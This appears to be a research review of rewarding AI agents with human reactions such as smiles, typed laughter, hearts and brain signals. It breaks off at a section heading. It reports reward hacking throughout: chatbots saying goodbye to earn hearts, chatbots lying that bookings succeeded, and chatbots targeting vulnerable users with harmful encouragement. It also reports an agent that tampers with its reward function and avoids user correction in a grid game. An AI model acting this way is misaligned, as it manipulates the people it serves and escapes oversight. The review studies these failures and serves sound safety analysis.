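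Adding more sensors may not solve the problem. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* cites a meta-analysis that could not confirm that different emotions produce distinct patterns of bodily response. Measures such as heart rate and facial muscle activity do carry more information about whether a feeling is pleasant, while sweating and pupil size mainly track arousal.

A passenger's pulse amplitude might drop at a near miss and also at the first view of the sea from a mountain road, in which case an agent rewarded for calm would learn to avoid both.

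Rewarding arousal instead can be worse. *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from a racing game in which players had rated their own arousal from moment to moment. The software estimated arousal in a new situation by averaging the ratings from the five most similar recorded moments.

An agent that maximised this estimate scored 3 points out of 16, compared with 12.3 for an agent that maximised its score. The first agent spent 60% of its time off the road and did not finish the first lap in the example the researchers show. They suggest that the agent reproduced players' mistakes because the players had rated them as highly arousing.

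Another agent tried to match the average arousal of 27 expert players over the course of the race. It scored 11 points, almost as many as the agent that maximised its score. Matching avoids the assumption that more arousal is always better or always worse, but it requires recordings of people who already do the task well. Matching the arousal of less skilled players did not, on its own, produce competent agents.

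### What a fixed predictor gains and loses

A predictor that stays fixed during training can evaluate millions of situations, which would tire a person. Zhuang's predictor processes 204 images a second, and McDuff and Kapoor needed only about 80 minutes of human driving to train theirs. Because no person is reacting while the agent trains, it also cannot earn reward by startling or amusing someone.

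The agent can still earn reward from the predictor's mistakes, as has also happened with a predictor of laughter. These mistakes are most likely in situations the recordings do not cover. Experienced drivers rarely wedge a car into a corner at full speed, but an agent just starting to learn may do so constantly. The network still outputs a number for such an image, with no sign that the number is unreliable. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor is specific to its driving scenario.

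Barthet's method makes this problem easier to detect, because the software can measure how far a situation is from the nearest human recording. An agent could ignore the prediction when that distance is large, much as a facial decoder could output "no evidence". Barthet and colleagues note that less predictable games would produce more situations with no close match.

A fixed predictor also cannot adapt to the person in the car. Zhuang's participants showed a weaker brain response when software did the braking than when they had to brake themselves. A predictor trained on drivers may therefore misjudge how passengers in a self-driving car respond.

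Recording the passengers would address this, but the decoder would again have to work on new people, which is difficult. In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 15 passengers in a simulator and trained a decoder to detect dangerous moments from it. Its balanced accuracy was 77% for people it had been trained on and 65% for new people. They did not use the decoder to control a car.

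## What happens when systems are optimised for smiles, laughter and hearts

The driving agents used predicted reactions as a guide to safe driving. Other researchers have made the reactions themselves the goal, training systems to get people to smile, laugh or tap a heart. This training most clearly helped a program that draws sketches, whose drawings people preferred afterwards. The clearest case of a system exploiting its reward was a chatbot that began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving.

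Smiles or hearts can increase because a system has improved or because it has learned to exploit the reward signal. Telling the two apart requires a separate measure that wasn't used in training, preferably people's own judgement of the work.

### Sketches tuned to viewers' faces

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, started from Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things like cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. It turns a list of 128 numbers, called a latent vector, into a series of pen strokes. A random vector usually produces a recognisable sketch, but sometimes a scribble.

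In a pilot study, seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Better-rated sketches evoked more amusement and contentment (correlations of 0.55 and 0.58), which the software detected mainly from smiles. They also evoked less sadness (−0.41) and less concentration (−0.58), which showed up as frowning.

The researchers then collected reactions from 28 viewers to 334 sketches. They measured each expression relative to that viewer's average, because some faces look happier at rest than others. One network, $D$, learned to predict the reactions from a sketch's latent vector $z$. Another, the generator, learned to change a random vector into a new one, $z'$, for which $D$ predicted more smiling and less frowning:

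$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\log D(z')$$

If the predicted value rises from 0.5 to 0.8, this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. No viewers were needed while the generator trained, because $D$'s predictions replaced their reactions.

In a double-blind test, 76 people looked at 536 new sketches from the original and the trained versions. The trained version's sketches prompted significantly more amusement and less sadness. The effects were small, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation if each version supplied half of the sketches. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended direction, but not significantly.

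In the more important test, 79 people said which of two sketches they preferred. They chose the trained version's sketch 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or 62% to 38%. Each person made about 59 choices, so the choices are not independent and the reported significance (p < 0.0001) is somewhat overstated. But the lead is large, and the generator's reward did not include these choices, so this is good evidence that the sketches improved.

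The sketches improved even though the reactions were unreliable. Jaques and colleagues noticed that viewers smiled at their own faces in the webcam and at the idea of an AI making drawings. One viewer smiled broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. The more sketches people had seen, the sadder and less focused they looked.

Some of these problems do more harm than others. People smile at their own webcam image whichever sketch is on the screen, so the generator can't get more of these smiles by drawing differently, and they only add noise. Smiles at scribbles do depend on the drawing, so the generator would have learned to scribble if scribbles had amused people more than good sketches did. In fact, its sketches of rhinoceroses became easier to recognise.

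The cat sketches are harder to interpret. After training, they had larger, smiling faces with whiskers. The larger face and whiskers probably make a sketch easier to recognise as a cat, but the smile doesn't, since real cats don't smile. People often smile back at a smiling face, so the generator may have learned to make viewers smile in a way that has little to do with drawing cats well. The study does not report preferences for cats separately. Even a clear preference wouldn't show whether the smile is a mistake, because that depends on whether the goal is a good likeness or a picture people enjoy.

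The generator also had few ways to get smiles without good sketches, because it could only choose a drawing. A version that could add captions might have learned that a joke under a bad sketch gets more smiles than a good sketch.

### A robot that tells jokes

For an entertainer, laughter is close to the goal, so there is less room to exploit it as a reward. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, built a robot that learned what kind of humour a listener liked. It could tell three types of jokes, pull grimaces, play sounds, or combine these. It learned which category to use, then picked at random within it. In total it had 108 jokes, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds.

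A webcam estimated how likely it was that the listener was smiling, and a microphone did the same for laughter. The reward was the average of the two:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{smile}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{laughter}}$$

The measurements ran from the punchline to the end of the action. The laughter average included only moments when the software detected a laugh, so that silence would not lower the score for a short laugh. An average smile score of 0.6 and a laugh score of 0.8 gave a reward of 0.7, while the same smile without a laugh gave 0.3.

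The robot estimated the value of each category $a$ from the listener's current mood:

$$Q(s,a) = w_{a,1}\,P(\text{smile}) + w_{a,2}\,P(\text{laughter})$$

The robot tried every category once, then chose the one with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Because the formula has no constant term, all estimates are close to zero when the listener is neither smiling nor laughing, so the robot had the least guidance with the listeners who were hardest to amuse.

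Each of 24 students listened to two sessions of 25 actions. In one session the robot learned, and in the other it chose at random. Half of the students heard the learning robot first. Over both sessions, it did not draw significantly more smiles and laughter: the average difference in reward was 0.012, with a standard error of 0.016. (The paper gives a p-value of .022 for this comparison, probably a misprint for .22.)

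Weber and colleagues then compared only the first sessions, where the learning robot did significantly better (p = .02). People who started with the learning robot were also more amused in their second session, when the robot chose at random, and the researchers suggest that first impressions carried over. A simpler explanation is that these 12 people happened to smile and laugh more easily. The two groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but someone can have a good sense of humour and rarely laugh aloud. The researchers also made this comparison only after their planned one showed no effect, so it is weak evidence that the robot learned anything useful.

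Laughter was also an imperfect guide to what people liked. The study's figures imply that about 18 of the 24 students laughed and smiled more in their first session, whichever robot they heard first. But 13 preferred the robot they heard last, and six preferred the one they heard first. At least seven students must therefore have preferred the robot that recorded less laughter and smiling from them.

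One reason may be that the learning robot varied its act less. It used a single category at least seven times in 88% of its sessions, compared with 17% for the random robot. Students rated the random robot as funnier on some questions, and Weber and colleagues think this was because of its greater variety. Each action was rewarded separately, so repeating a type of joke did not lower the reward until the listener stopped laughing at it. Even then, the robot would have been slow to change. Akalin and Loutfi (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* that social signals tend to change gradually, which slows learning, and a session of 25 actions leaves little time to adapt.

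This robot could not have learned much manipulation, because the researchers had written or chosen everything it could do. But the study shows that rewarding each laugh can make a performance repetitive.

### Chatbots rewarded for typed laughter

Typed laughter is more deliberate than a facial reaction. People can't always suppress a smile, but they choose to type "haha", perhaps out of politeness. The laughter is still implicit feedback if they are just replying to the chatbot and not trying to train it.

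For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. They then trained new chatbots on these records, rewarding them when the user's messages showed signs of a good conversation. One reward counted how often the user typed "ha". For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues continued this work with about 45,000 exchanges and also counted expressions like "lol".

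A chatbot that learns from old records can't test whether a new phrase works, so it may wrongly estimate that nonsense will earn a high reward. The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original language model:

$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the original model gives the next word $a$, $\pi$ is the new model's, and $c$ sets how much the reward $r$ counts. If the original model gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the new one gives it 0.4, the penalty is log(0.4 / 0.1), or 1.39.

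Without this penalty, chatbots exploited another part of the reward, which gave points for question words and question marks. One asked a question in every message, always used the maximum length, and produced phrases like "where did you say to me?" This shows that a chatbot can easily exploit a reward for its own words, but rewards that depend on the user's reply are harder for it to earn.

With the penalty, the chatbots trained on typed laughter became more supportive and cheerful than those trained on other rewards. The researchers measured this by counting phrases such as "you're not alone" and "happy for you". The chatbots probably picked up this style because warm messages had often preceded laughter in the records. But they did not clearly become funny. In the 2019 study, users rarely laughed when talking to any of the chatbots, and the one trained on laughter alone did not clearly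 get more laughter than the others.

New users also rated the chatbots from 1 to 7. The table shows the results for the stronger of the two original models.

| Chatbot | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.11 | 4.66 |
| Trained on users' typed laughter | 1.96 | 2.33 |
| Trained on positive sentiment in users' messages | 2.47 | 3.23 |
| Trained on users' button votes | 2.14 | 2.91 |

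The chatbot's quality also fell when the reward was explicit feedback from buttons, so the training method or the small amount of data is a more likely cause than the use of laughter as a reward. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the chatbots had too few examples to learn from and settled on a narrow range of messages that had earned high rewards. With the weaker original model, the laughter-trained chatbot's quality rating (2.53) was about the same as the original's (2.65).

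The chatbots trained on a mixture of rewards in the 2020 study are a better example of users' reactions improving while quality falls. They drew more laughter and more positive messages from users than the original model did, but the two main versions scored totals of about 12 and 11 out of 35 across five ratings, compared with 16 for the original. Anyone monitoring only the users' reactions would have concluded that the chatbots had improved.

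### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, called a "Love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, call this an implicit signal. But adding a heart is a deliberate expression of approval, so it is closer to explicit feedback, even if the user means it as thanks rather than as a rating.

About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive one. This model had an AUC of 0.85 on later conversations. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

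| Weight of predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The 28% increase is statistically solid but amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% figure is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness scores came from a model trained on annotators' choices, and the safety figures from a separate set of test prompts. Han and colleagues report small losses in safety and a 16% drop in helpfulness at the highest weight, although they write in their introduction that the training maintained both.

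Users often tapped a heart as they ended a conversation, so in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The farewell may not have caused the heart, since the user's decision to leave could explain both. But the predictor only had to learn that they went together, and the chatbot then learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes did so turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many of the follow-up questions that would have kept the conversation going.

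However, the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. They appeared in an additional 2.1% or so of replies. Even if each of these replies was twice as likely as average to receive a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%, not 28%. Most of the increase probably came from the chatbot's change in tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

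This makes it hard to say how much of the 28% was improvement. Someone who wants company may be better off with a warmer chatbot. But in one of the paper's examples, a user says they are unhappy, and both replies ask what is wrong. The one with the higher predicted score then adds general reassurance and a list of resources instead of ending on the question. A user might well thank the chatbot for this and still have preferred to talk. Nobody asked users whether the conversation had helped them, and the study does not report whether they came back more often.

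Meta used such signals more cautiously when training its chatbots that play characters, as *CharacterFlywheel* describes (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Meta built models to predict hearts, thumbs-up reactions and other user behaviour, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. It used only two of these models, which predicted a thumbs up and whether the user would continue the conversation, and only to select training examples. The main reward came from the choices of trained annotators.

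Users' written reactions can mislead in a less obvious way. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested different rewards for a mental health chatbot on simulated users. When they selected replies likely to win agreement and avoid disagreement, the share of exchanges in which users agreed rose by 7.3 percentage points and signs of distress fell by 1.8 points. Users also wrote almost three fewer words per message, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were revealing less rather than feeling better. Selecting for longer messages had the opposite effect, with more distress and rumination.

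These results depend on how realistic the simulated users were. The version given to real people balanced many signals at once and increased the number who came back. Coming back is also a reaction, though, and people may return to a chatbot that isn't helping them.

### Jokes for a predicted audience

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, removed people from the training altogether. A language model chatted with a second model about office tasks, such as sorting a supply closet. The partner sometimes joked, teased or complained, which gave the first model a chance to be funny. A third model, the audience, then predicted how the partner would react. The more likely its response was to begin with laughter, the higher the score for humour:

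$$T = \frac{\max(L + 18.4,\ 0)}{18.4}$$

$L$ is the natural logarithm of the probability of laughter. If it is −14, the reply scores 0.24.

Larson tested this reward for shortcuts by adding short expressions to existing replies. Adding "Haha!" raised $L$ by 6.36 on average, which makes laughter almost 600 times as likely. A reply that scored 0.24 would then score 0.58 without being any funnier. Adding "Nice!" raised $L$ by only 1.19, and "Okay." had almost no effect.

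The partner's laughter also inflated the score, because the audience model predicted more laughter if the partner had already laughed, whatever the reply was like. Larson's original filter missed this because it removed laughter only from the trained model's messages. A later version removed laughter from both speakers' messages before they were passed to the audience model.

The later filter reduced the effect of "Haha!", "lol" and similar expressions to almost nothing. But it did not recognise three emoji or the emoticon "xD", which still raised $L$ by 4.4 to 5.6. Writing "(laughs)" raised $L$ by about 2.

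Larson also tried to reward replies that were surprising but still made sense, using a measure of similarity between sentences. This reward accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words in random order. Adding a check for fluent language excluded the scrambled replies but also some witty ones, so Larson used neither version of the reward in training.

The trained model improved on a combined score for staying on topic, avoiding repetition, keeping to the required format and being funny. The average rose from 0.652 to 0.742, and the number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. Humour contributed almost nothing to this. Its score rose by 0.009, short of Larson's target of 0.015. A rise of 0.009 adds less than 0.5% to the combined score, which rose by 14% in total. Two repetitions of the test also missed the target, one of them narrowly.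 No people rated the replies, so even the small gain in humour may not mean that people would find the model funnier.

Larson found no sign that the trained model exploited the four expressions the filter had missed. In about 150,000 replies, the most common one appeared at most 15 times per 16,000, and the others at most twice. The "Haha!" result therefore shows a weakness in the reward, but it doesn't show that an agent learned to exploit it.

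But the model may never have discovered these shortcuts. It learned by comparing eight conversations at a time, each with up to ten replies, and becoming more likely to produce those that scored higher. At the rates Larson observed, the most common of the four expressions would appear in fewer than one in ten of these comparisons, and each of the others in about one in a hundred. The final run also lasted only 200 training steps. A model that used emoji more often at the start, or trained for longer, would have had many more chances to learn that they raise its score.

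## The incentive to produce reactions instead of results

A chatbot that gets hearts by saying goodbye too often does little harm, but a more capable agent with a similar reward would have more ways to get it. In 2006, two researchers argued about an extreme version of this problem, using smiles as the example.

### A machine that learns from happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked how people could stay safe among machines far more intelligent than themselves. He distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a clever enough machine could find loopholes. He proposed giving machines values instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this detector permanently into more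 powerful machines, which would receive reward when people were happy and lose it when they were unhappy.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against maximising a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people, and suggested adding predictions of health and wealth to the reward. He also proposed rewarding a machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract their company without forcing itself on them, but this would reward charm directly.

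Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter. In a passage quoted in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he asked whether the detector would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human face, and whether the galaxy would then "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". If each picture counts as a smile, a powerful machine could earn far more reward by making pictures than by making people happy.

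In an email, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector that recognises expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a young machine is too weak to fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, so people get no chance to correct it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, there would be so many that people's frowns would have almost no effect on its total reward.

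In a second email, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and putting them in the right categories. Suppose a detector learns from pictures of smiling people as positive examples and pictures of dogs, cats and boats as negative examples. The rules "smiling people" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all the pictures. They differ only on smiley faces, which were not in the training data. A more intelligent machine would easily tell a smiley face from a person, but that ability does not determine which rule its reward follows.

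Hibbard had already revised his design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could also produce the agreement, with tiny loudspeakers that say "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify humans as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He also gave up the idea of a permanently fixed detector.

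Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails, because a machine can recognize that a shape is not a face and still earn reward for making it. His claim that a detector that keeps learning from people would probably reject smiley faces is more plausible. But even a detector that identified every smile correctly would leave a larger problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard acknowledges that his 2001 proposal may cause AI agents to alter people so that they express more happiness. His illustration shows a robot that first earns reward by helping someone and then operates on the person's brain, so that the reward no longer depends on any help.

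### Ten units of effort

The same incentive can arise without superintelligence. Suppose a household robot has ten units of effort to spend each day. One unit of work, such as cleaning, adds 0.3 to its smile score, and one unit of charm, such as telling jokes, adds 0.5. If it spends $w$ units on work and the rest on charm, its score is

$$0.3w + 0.5(10 - w) = 5 - 0.2w$$

A full day of work scores 3 and a day without any work scores 5, so a robot that maximises this score leaves the floor dirty.

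Jokes probably lose their effect with repetition. If each unit of charm adds 0.05 less than the one before, the fifth adds 0.3, the same as a unit of work. The robot then earns the most reward by spending four or five units on charm and the rest on cleaning, so almost half its effort goes to entertainment.

In the first example, a separate reward of more than 0.2 per unit of work would make honest work the best plan. But someone would have to measure how much the robot had cleaned, and implicit feedback was supposed to make such measurement unnecessary.

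In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. They add that the system may not act on the incentive, for example because it has too little data or training.

### Three ways to earn an undeserved smile

The robot could get smiles without cleaning by fooling the sensor, by pleasing its owner in some other way, or by changing its owner.

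| Route | What the robot might do | Does the owner really smile? | Would a perfect smile detector prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling the sensor | Hold a photograph of a smiling face in front of the camera | No | Yes |
| Pleasing the person without doing the task | Tell jokes and leave the floor dirty | Yes | No |
| Changing the person | Clean badly until the owner expects little, then slightly better | Yes | No |

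The "Haha!" that inflated a language model's humour score is an example of fooling the sensor. The smiling cats may be a mild case of a model pleasing people without drawing better.

Researchers use several overlapping terms for these behaviours. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces an agent's reward. The photograph is an example, because it corrupts the information the reward depends on. Feedback tampering is influence on how people train or update the reward function. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with the process that produces it.

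In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the term "feedback gaming" to mean getting positive feedback from people through harmful means, such as manipulation or deception. They regard it as a form of feedback tampering, despite the word "gaming".

Whether telling a joke while the floor is still dirty is tampering therefore depends on whether the owner's mood counts as part of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues seem to think it can. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, and say this would be tampering if the algorithms' task is to provide useful content.

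### Chatbots that learned to target vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues trained language models on user approval to see whether the models would game the feedback. The approval was explicit feedback, like a thumbs up, from other language models playing the users. But smiles create the same incentive, because the chatbot is rewarded for pleasing the user whether or not it has helped.

The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to avoid harmful replies. Each round of training taught the model to imitate the conversations with the best feedback and avoid those with the worst. The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in total.

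| Conversation | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their opinion | To agree, even with extreme views |

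When every simulated user rewarded such replies, the chatbot learned them within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise that 2% from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An agent can gain reward from harmful encouragement even if only 2% of users are vulnerable to it. Suppose the encouragement gains 1 point with a vulnerable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user, but encouraging only the vulnerable users would gain 0.02.

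An agent needs information about a user to target that person's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among them. A household robot that learned from its owner's face every day could discover the owner's individual weaknesses.

The obvious safeguards helped less than the researchers had expected. Training on conversations from standard safety datasets did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

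The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. A test that uses typical conversations is unlikely to trigger behaviour that appears only with a few people.

The main limitation is that the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice task unrealistic. They cite some related evidence from real people. In a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), training on human feedback led language models to mislead evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct.

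### Why larger models were safer in one task and worse in others

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the tasks with 11 models of different sizes. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to them than to the other users.

Larger models behaved better in the therapy task, where the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, but worse in the advice and politics tasks, where the correlations were 0.81 and 0.72 respectively.

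To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually changed the advice task to resemble the therapy task. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The results came close to those of the therapy task only when the prompt also explicitly described vulnerable users and their writing style no longer revealed their vulnerability. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's need for approval.

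Larger models did better in the therapy task because of their safety training, not their size. Two medium-sized models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots.

A chatbot could earn a high reward without encouraging anything dangerous, because asking the user a question also raised satisfaction in the therapy and advice tasks. As in the effort example, the outcome depends on how much reward harmless ways of pleasing people earn compared with harmful ones, and on which of them the agent tries.

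*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Both measures are necessary because a model may use these techniques without changing what people believe or do.

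### Social reward hacking

Most of these simulated conversations ended after one or two replies. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) discusses relationships that last for months. It defines "social reward hacking" as an AI using social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term reward but harm the person's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, more personal information or better ratings.

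Flattery is one example. Another is discouraging people from leaving, as Replika chatbots have done with users who wanted to delete the app. Kirk and colleagues argue that such behaviour may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people cannot guard against it as they would against a fraudster.

A long relationship also makes it more realistic that an agent could gain reward by changing the person. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot may judge it by different standards than they did at first. Kirk and colleagues conclude that an AI can affect both what a person wants and how the person evaluates the AI, so neither is a fixed target for training.

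Their article is an argument rather than an experiment, and its definition is hard to apply because a comforting reply may be good for someone both now and later, and nobody can measure long-term well-being from a smile. Treating every change in a person as harm would not work either. Carroll and colleagues note that people change without being manipulated and that some influence is good for them, as when a news service corrects a false belief.

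### Would involuntary signals be safer?

People cannot easily fake brain responses, so using them as reward instead of smiles or ratings protects an agent from dishonest people. An employee who wanted a rival's robot to fail could keep pressing the wrong button, but would struggle to produce an error-related potential (ErrP) each time the robot did something right. Using brain responses would also remove polite smiles from the reward.

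Measuring a person's real reaction does not stop an agent from causing that reaction instead of doing its task. If an agent leaves the floor dirty and tells jokes, and the owner really is amused, a signal that measures real amusement would reward the jokes too.

A robot that loses reward for each ErrP could avoid the penalty by doing good work, but also by making its mistakes hard to notice, such as by making them slowly or while the person is looking elsewhere. If ErrPs depend on a difference between what people expect and what they see, a robot that always fails in the same way might also provoke fewer of them as people get used to the failure. No experiment seems to have given a robot the chance to learn these strategies.

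Involuntary signals even remove one defence, because someone who realises that a robot is flattering them may be unable to withhold the reaction.

### Judging plans by what people want now

In his 2015 book, Hibbard proposes that an agent should judge each possible future by the values people have now. A model of each person as they are today would explore a simulation of that future and rate it from 0 to 1. With invented ratings, the household robot's choice might look like this:

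| Plan | Rating by the owner afterwards | Rating by the owner as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tell jokes and leave the floor dirty | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Operate on the owner's brain | 1.0 | 0 |

Surgery is the best plan according to later ratings, but cleaning is best according to present ratings. Using present ratings could block all three routes, because the person rates the whole outcome instead of reacting to part of it.

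The method needs an extremely good model of every person, and Hibbard calls his own design "collectivist and intrusive". It also risks freezing people's values. He asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that the agent has to relearn people's values regularly. But if the agent has changed people in the meantime, even by accident, it will learn the changed values.

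Everitt and colleagues use a small grid game to show another difficulty. The agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes them, but the agent can also alter the reward function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes the function so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects them all.

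An agent that judges plans by its current reward function has no reason to produce reactions instead of results. However, if it anticipates that a correction from the user would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though no correction will come, it accepts the user's correction and collects diamonds.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption is doubtful when the reward depends on a person's mood, because mood also affects how the person behaves.

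No one appears to have tested Hibbard's method with facial or brain signals. The closest equivalent is the fixed predictor used in the driving and sketching experiments, which gives the agent no person to influence during training. But the predictor estimates people's reactions, not their opinion of the whole outcome, so an agent could still learn to please people without doing the task.

### Treating reactions only as evidence

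Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that treats feedback only as evidence about what its owner wants has no incentive to influence that feedback except to make it more informative.

Suppose the robot tells a joke while taking a new route past the cat's bowl, and the owner would smile at the joke with probability 0.9 whether or not they liked the route. If the software accounts for this, a smile won't change its estimate of whether the owner likes the route, so the robot gains nothing from the joke. But software that ignores the joke might assume that the owner would smile with probability 0.6 if they liked the route and 0.2 if they didn't. One smile would then raise the estimated probability that the owner likes the route from 0.5 to 0.75.

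The designer has to specify these probabilities because the agent never observes the owner's true wishes and so cannot check whether the probabilities are right. Even if they are, the agent might seek information in unwelcome ways. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. A system that reads brain responses could probe people without asking.

EMPATHIC used spectators' facial expressions as feedback, but the taxi in its tests could affect those expressions only by driving. The tests therefore do not show whether the method would still work with an agent that could make people smile by telling jokes.

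### Rewarding only the immediate reaction

Changing a person often costs reward at first. Suppose that cleaning badly today loses the robot 2 points but lowers the owner's expectations, which gains it 1 point on every later day. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the later gains are worth

$$0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$$

The plan therefore increases the agent's discounted return. It no longer does so when $\gamma$ falls below two thirds, and at $\gamma = 0$ the agent ignores the later gains. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommender systems, which cannot make someone addicted with one recommendation but might with many.

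However, a joke earns its smile at once, so training an agent only on immediate reward does not discourage joking. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to lie and flatter even though training looked only one or two replies ahead. The researchers did not see significantly more harm in trials with up to ten replies, but the training was unstable, so longer planning could still be more dangerous.

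Immediate reward also makes some useful work harder to learn. A robot might have to move the chairs before it can clean under the table, and the owner may not smile until the end.

The robot arm that learned gestures from ErrPs used only immediate rewards, but that experiment did not test whether they prevent manipulation.

### Measuring the work separately

In the effort example, let smiles have weight $\beta$ and let a separate measure add $b$ points per unit of work. Work then earns more than charm if

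$$b > 0.2\beta$$

If the weight $\beta$ on human reactions shrinks towards zero during training, even a small reward for the task will eventually outweigh them. DQN-TAMER used a shrinking weight with facial expressions, and Xu and colleagues used one with EEG. These agents had hardly any opportunity to manipulate anyone, so the experiments do not show that a task reward prevents manipulation.

The measure also has to cover the whole job. If a dust sensor checks only the middle of the room, the robot will clean the middle and spend the rest of its effort telling jokes.

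### Asking again later

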